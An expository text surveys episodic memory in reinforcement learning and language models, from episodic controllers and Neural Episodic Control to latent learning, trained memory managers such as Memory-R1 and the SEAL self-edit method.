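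The episodic controller does badly when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose turning left gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, while turning right always gives 2. After one lucky left turn, the entry for left is 10 and can never fall, so the controller keeps turning left and averages 1 per run. A TD learner with a small learning rate would end up with values near 1 for left and 2 for right, and turn right. Blundell and colleagues acknowledge that their rule suits only environments with little randomness.

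A controller could instead keep every return and average the ones it retrieves, which is the simplest method that *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience* describes. Unlike an ordinary average, this would let the controller choose which records to average after seeing the present situation. Suppose a rat has turned left twice in bright light, for returns of 8 and 10, and once in dim light, for 0. Right turns have always returned 3. The overall average for left is 6, so the rat would turn left even in dim light. If it used only the record nearest to its present situation, it would expect 0 from turning left in dim light and would turn right. A table with separate values for bright and dim light would lead to the same choice, but someone would have had to decide beforehand that light mattered.

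Lengyel and Dayan compared their episodic controller with a planner in simulated decision trees. The planner's calculations contained random errors, to represent the difficulty of searching ahead with a limited working memory. When both had little experience, the episodic controller earned more reward. At that stage the options look almost equally good to the planner, so a small error can lead it to the wrong one, whereas repeating a past success takes no calculation. The advantage lasted longer when each choice could lead to more places. With more experience the planner overtook the episodic controller, which hardly improved.

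Lengyel and Dayan set the size of the errors by hand, so their simulations show only that episodic control can be the best method early on. They suggest that animals start with episodic control, then plan, and finally form habits. Rats do shift from relying on the hippocampus to relying on the striatum, as in Packard and McGaugh's maze, but such experiments had not properly tested for a planning stage in between.

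### Arcade games and animals

Blundell and colleagues tested their program on five Atari video games. At first it learned faster on all five than the programs it was compared with, although some of them eventually overtook it on two. Between 10 and 60 per cent of the situations it met were exact repeats, which a table can simply look up. In three-dimensional mazes, fewer than one in a thousand situations were exact repeats. The program still learned quickly to collect apples there, though a conventional learner eventually collected them more efficiently.

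In this program, a fixed formula decided which situations counted as similar. *Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017) used reward to train a network to do this instead. The network turned each screen into a list of numbers, called a key, which was stored with an estimate of the return. Training then adjusted the network so that the entries it retrieved predicted returns better. Reward trained only how the new program looked things up, not what it recorded. It stored every experience, because learning when to write would have been slow.

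Pritzel and colleagues tested Neural Episodic Control on 57 games, scoring random play as 0 and human play as 100 per cent. After a million frames, or under five hours of play, its median score was 16.7 per cent, while DQN, a standard program that learned values with a neural network, scored −0.7. After 40 million frames, Neural Episodic Control reached 83.3 per cent, but an improved DQN that replayed its most informative experiences reached 89.0.

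These programs are now mainly of historical interest. Each entry in their records contained only a situation and a number, so, like a cached value, it could not distinguish food from water. Lengyel and Dayan, by contrast, call their controller goal-directed because the remembered episode includes the outcome itself, so a rat that had lost its taste for the food could take that into account.

Animals may need such records more than laboratory tasks suggest. In *Reinforcement Learning and Episodic Memory in Humans and Animals*, Gershman and Daw (2017) point out that standard experiments are simple, whereas real situations are complex and only partly visible, and may never recur exactly. An animal then has few experiences of any one state to average. Gershman and Daw propose that memory for single events helps animals learn from little data and connect actions with rewards that come much later.

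Direct evidence for this is limited. *Why might animals remember?* notes that it is easier to observe a bird finding its hidden food than to work out which learning algorithm it uses. In the paper's simulations, episodic control learned fastest but tended to get stuck on an early, mediocre solution. Programs that used stored events to retrain a slower learner did better in the long run, so brains that use stored events in both ways might have an advantage. *One shot reinforcement learning decisions engage hippocampus* (Iyer, 2025) links people's decisions based on a single experience to the hippocampus.

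### Learning within an episode

Reward can also train a network to remember things without changing its weights each time. A recurrent network can carry information forward because it feeds its activity at one moment into the next. In 2018 Jane Wang and colleagues used reward to train such networks on many short problems of the same kind, such as choosing between two levers with different chances of paying out. The better lever changed from problem to problem, so the network had to learn to use recent outcomes rather than a fixed preference. After the researchers froze its weights, it could still find the better lever in a new problem.

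The slow training had given the network a skill that let it learn a particular fact (the left lever is better today) within a few presses. That fact existed only in the network's activity and vanished when the activity was reset. Wang and colleagues proposed that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex in a similar way.

Reward doesn't always train this skill. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026), agents had to look for an object near the start of a maze and remember it until they reached a distant junction, where it indicated which way to turn. When only the correct turn earned a reward, three of the five kinds of memory network performed at chance. An extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations raised their success rates by 42 to 48 percentage points, though it didn't indicate which turn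 was correct. Without this extra reward, the agents had probably seldom gone to look at the object, so they had no memory of it for the main reward to strengthen.

In another task, the agents had to discover an invisible path, and each step off it sent them back to the start. Exploring helped only the agents that could retain what they found, and the same bonus lowered the success rate of an agent without memory from 6 per cent to almost nothing.

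Language models have a similar short-term memory in the context window, the text that a model can take in at one time. If a user writes that Anna lives in Lyon, the model can then answer questions about where Anna lives, who lives in Lyon, and which country Anna lives in. This takes one exposure and no change to the model's weights. But a new conversation starts with an empty window and the same weights, so the fact is lost. A longer window would only postpone the loss. For the fact to last, training has to put it into the weights, or a program has to save it elsewhere and return it to the window when needed.

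### What trained weights fail to reuse

In *Latent learning* (2025), Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues compared these two kinds of lasting memory. They suspected that weights store a fact in a form suited to the task in which the model encountered it, so the model fails when a later task needs the fact in another form.

Researchers trained models from scratch on 4,096 invented codebooks, each of which translated 40 symbols into other symbols. Some training texts listed a codebook's translations, and others used the codebook to encode a message. For some codebooks, they left certain symbols out of every message but kept them in the lists. The models could recite the lists, and they could encode the missing symbols correctly if the list was in the context window. But when they had to encode those symbols from memory, their accuracy was close to zero.

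The models had stored the translations and learned how to encode, but they couldn't combine the two. They did equally badly on reversed facts, a failure known as the reversal curse. In both experiments, putting a relevant training text back into the context window, along with some irrelevant ones, greatly improved performance. Retrieving only irrelevant texts hardly helped, nor did training on more text at a time.

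A third experiment resembled Tolman's with rats. Agents learned to find 15 objects in a maze and often passed five others that were never their goal. When one of those five later became the goal, the agents did poorly. Retrieving records of earlier trips helped significantly, but they still did much worse than on familiar goals. Agents trained by reward and agents trained to copy good routes both had this problem, so reward wasn't its source. The reward-trained agents also had to reconstruct what they saw during training, so they hadn't simply ignored their surroundings.

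Even with the right record in their input, the models did well only if they had learned how to use retrieved text. In the first two experiments, some training texts contained both a piece of information and a use of it, such as a codebook followed by a message that used it. When Lampinen and colleagues removed these texts, accuracy with retrieval fell to about 6 per cent for the codebooks and 12 per cent for reversed facts.

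Weights may still support some flexible use. In the paper's tests with more natural text, models without retrieval could reverse facts fairly well if related facts gave the answer away. For instance, a model that has learned a lot about birds may guess that eagles have wings. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar associations may explain why a model that had read about the Pangolin chatbot answered in German.

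The main limitation is that the researchers chose which record to retrieve. A real system has to find the relevant record among thousands, often from a question that shares few words with it. Animal experiments also leave some doubt about how much latent learning depends on episodic memory, because hippocampal damage impaired latent learning in some studies but not in others.

### Teaching a model to keep notes

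An agent that uses a store also has to select what to write in it. *Memory-R1* (2025) uses reward to train a language model, the memory manager, to maintain notes on a long conversation. After each new turn, the system picks out the important information and looks up related notes. The manager then chooses whether to add a note, update one, delete one or do nothing. If a user says that her sister lives in Leeds, and a month later says that the sister has moved to York, the manager should update the old note, because adding another would leave two conflicting notes.

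A second language model answers questions using the notes, and the manager earns a reward if its changes help that model answer correctly. The second model's weights stay fixed during this stage, so any improvement has to come from the notes. In the next stage, the manager stays fixed and the second model learns from reward to pick out the relevant notes from search results.

The word "York" comes from the user, so the reward doesn't have to supply it. Once trained, the manager can save a stranger's birth date the first time someone mentions it, without any reward. The limit of one bit per right-or-wrong reward applies to learning how to make these choices, not to how much the notes can hold.

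A note may prove useful only weeks after the manager adds it, so it is hard to tell which decision to reward. *DeltaMem* (2026) gives earlier feedback by comparing the notes after each session with a generated version of what they should contain. It also rewards the model for following the required format and for finding the existing notes that need changing. This feedback gives the model more information than a reward for the final answer, but it is closer to showing the model the right answer, and the model will learn any mistakes in the generated notes.

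The evidence that these methods work is still thin. *Mem-α* (2025), which trains a model to run a more elaborate memory system, describes the results of earlier attempts as preliminary. *DeltaMem* points out that Memory-R1 trained both of its models directly on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations that researchers also use to compare memory systems. Many competing systems had no such training, so part of any advantage Memory-R1 has on LoCoMo may come from familiarity with the kind of question it contains. A fairer test would use new kinds of conversation. Emptying the notes and asking the same questions again would also show how many of the answers had come from the notes.

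### Rewarding good study material

Reward can also train a model to prepare material for its own weights. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, call their method SEAL and compare it to a student rewriting lecture notes before an exam. Training has an inner and an outer loop:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, which the researchers call a self-edit.
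2. Supervised fine-tuning on this text changes a copy of the model.
3. The changed copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The self-edit that produces the best copy earns a reward, and the original model trains on it so that it writes more like that in future.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could be any program that changes the model, but SEAL limits it to training data and settings. Zweiger and colleagues found PPO and GRPO unstable for training SEAL, so they used a form of rejection fine-tuning for the last step.

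The passage supplies the facts and supervised training stores them, while reward trains the model to write text, called self-edits, that it will learn well from. The tests used the same model and SQuAD passages as Tang and colleagues' later work on the skill vector. Two rounds of reward training raised accuracy from 39.7 to 47.0 per cent, slightly above the 46.3 per cent the model reached with material from the much larger GPT-4.1. The rewarded self-edits tended to break a passage into simple, separate facts.

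When the model had to absorb 200 passages at once, reward training raised accuracy from 41.0 to 43.8 per cent, a gain of 2.8 points, down from 7.3. Some of the benefit may come from length, since the rewarded self-edits were more detailed and asking for longer ones also helped. But Zweiger and colleagues report that reward training added a similar amount even when the model was asked for longer self-edits.

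The method takes a lot of compute because scoring each self-edit requires fine-tuning and testing a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds with 50 passages and five self-edits per passage require 500 copies, or about four to six hours if they run one after another. Every training passage also needs its own set of questions, so a model can't yet use the method on unlabelled documents, although Zweiger and colleagues suggest that it might write its own questions.

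They also updated the model's weights after each passage in a series, and its accuracy on the earlier passages declined as the updates accumulated. Separate notes don't interfere with one another in this way, though a memory manager can still delete the wrong one.
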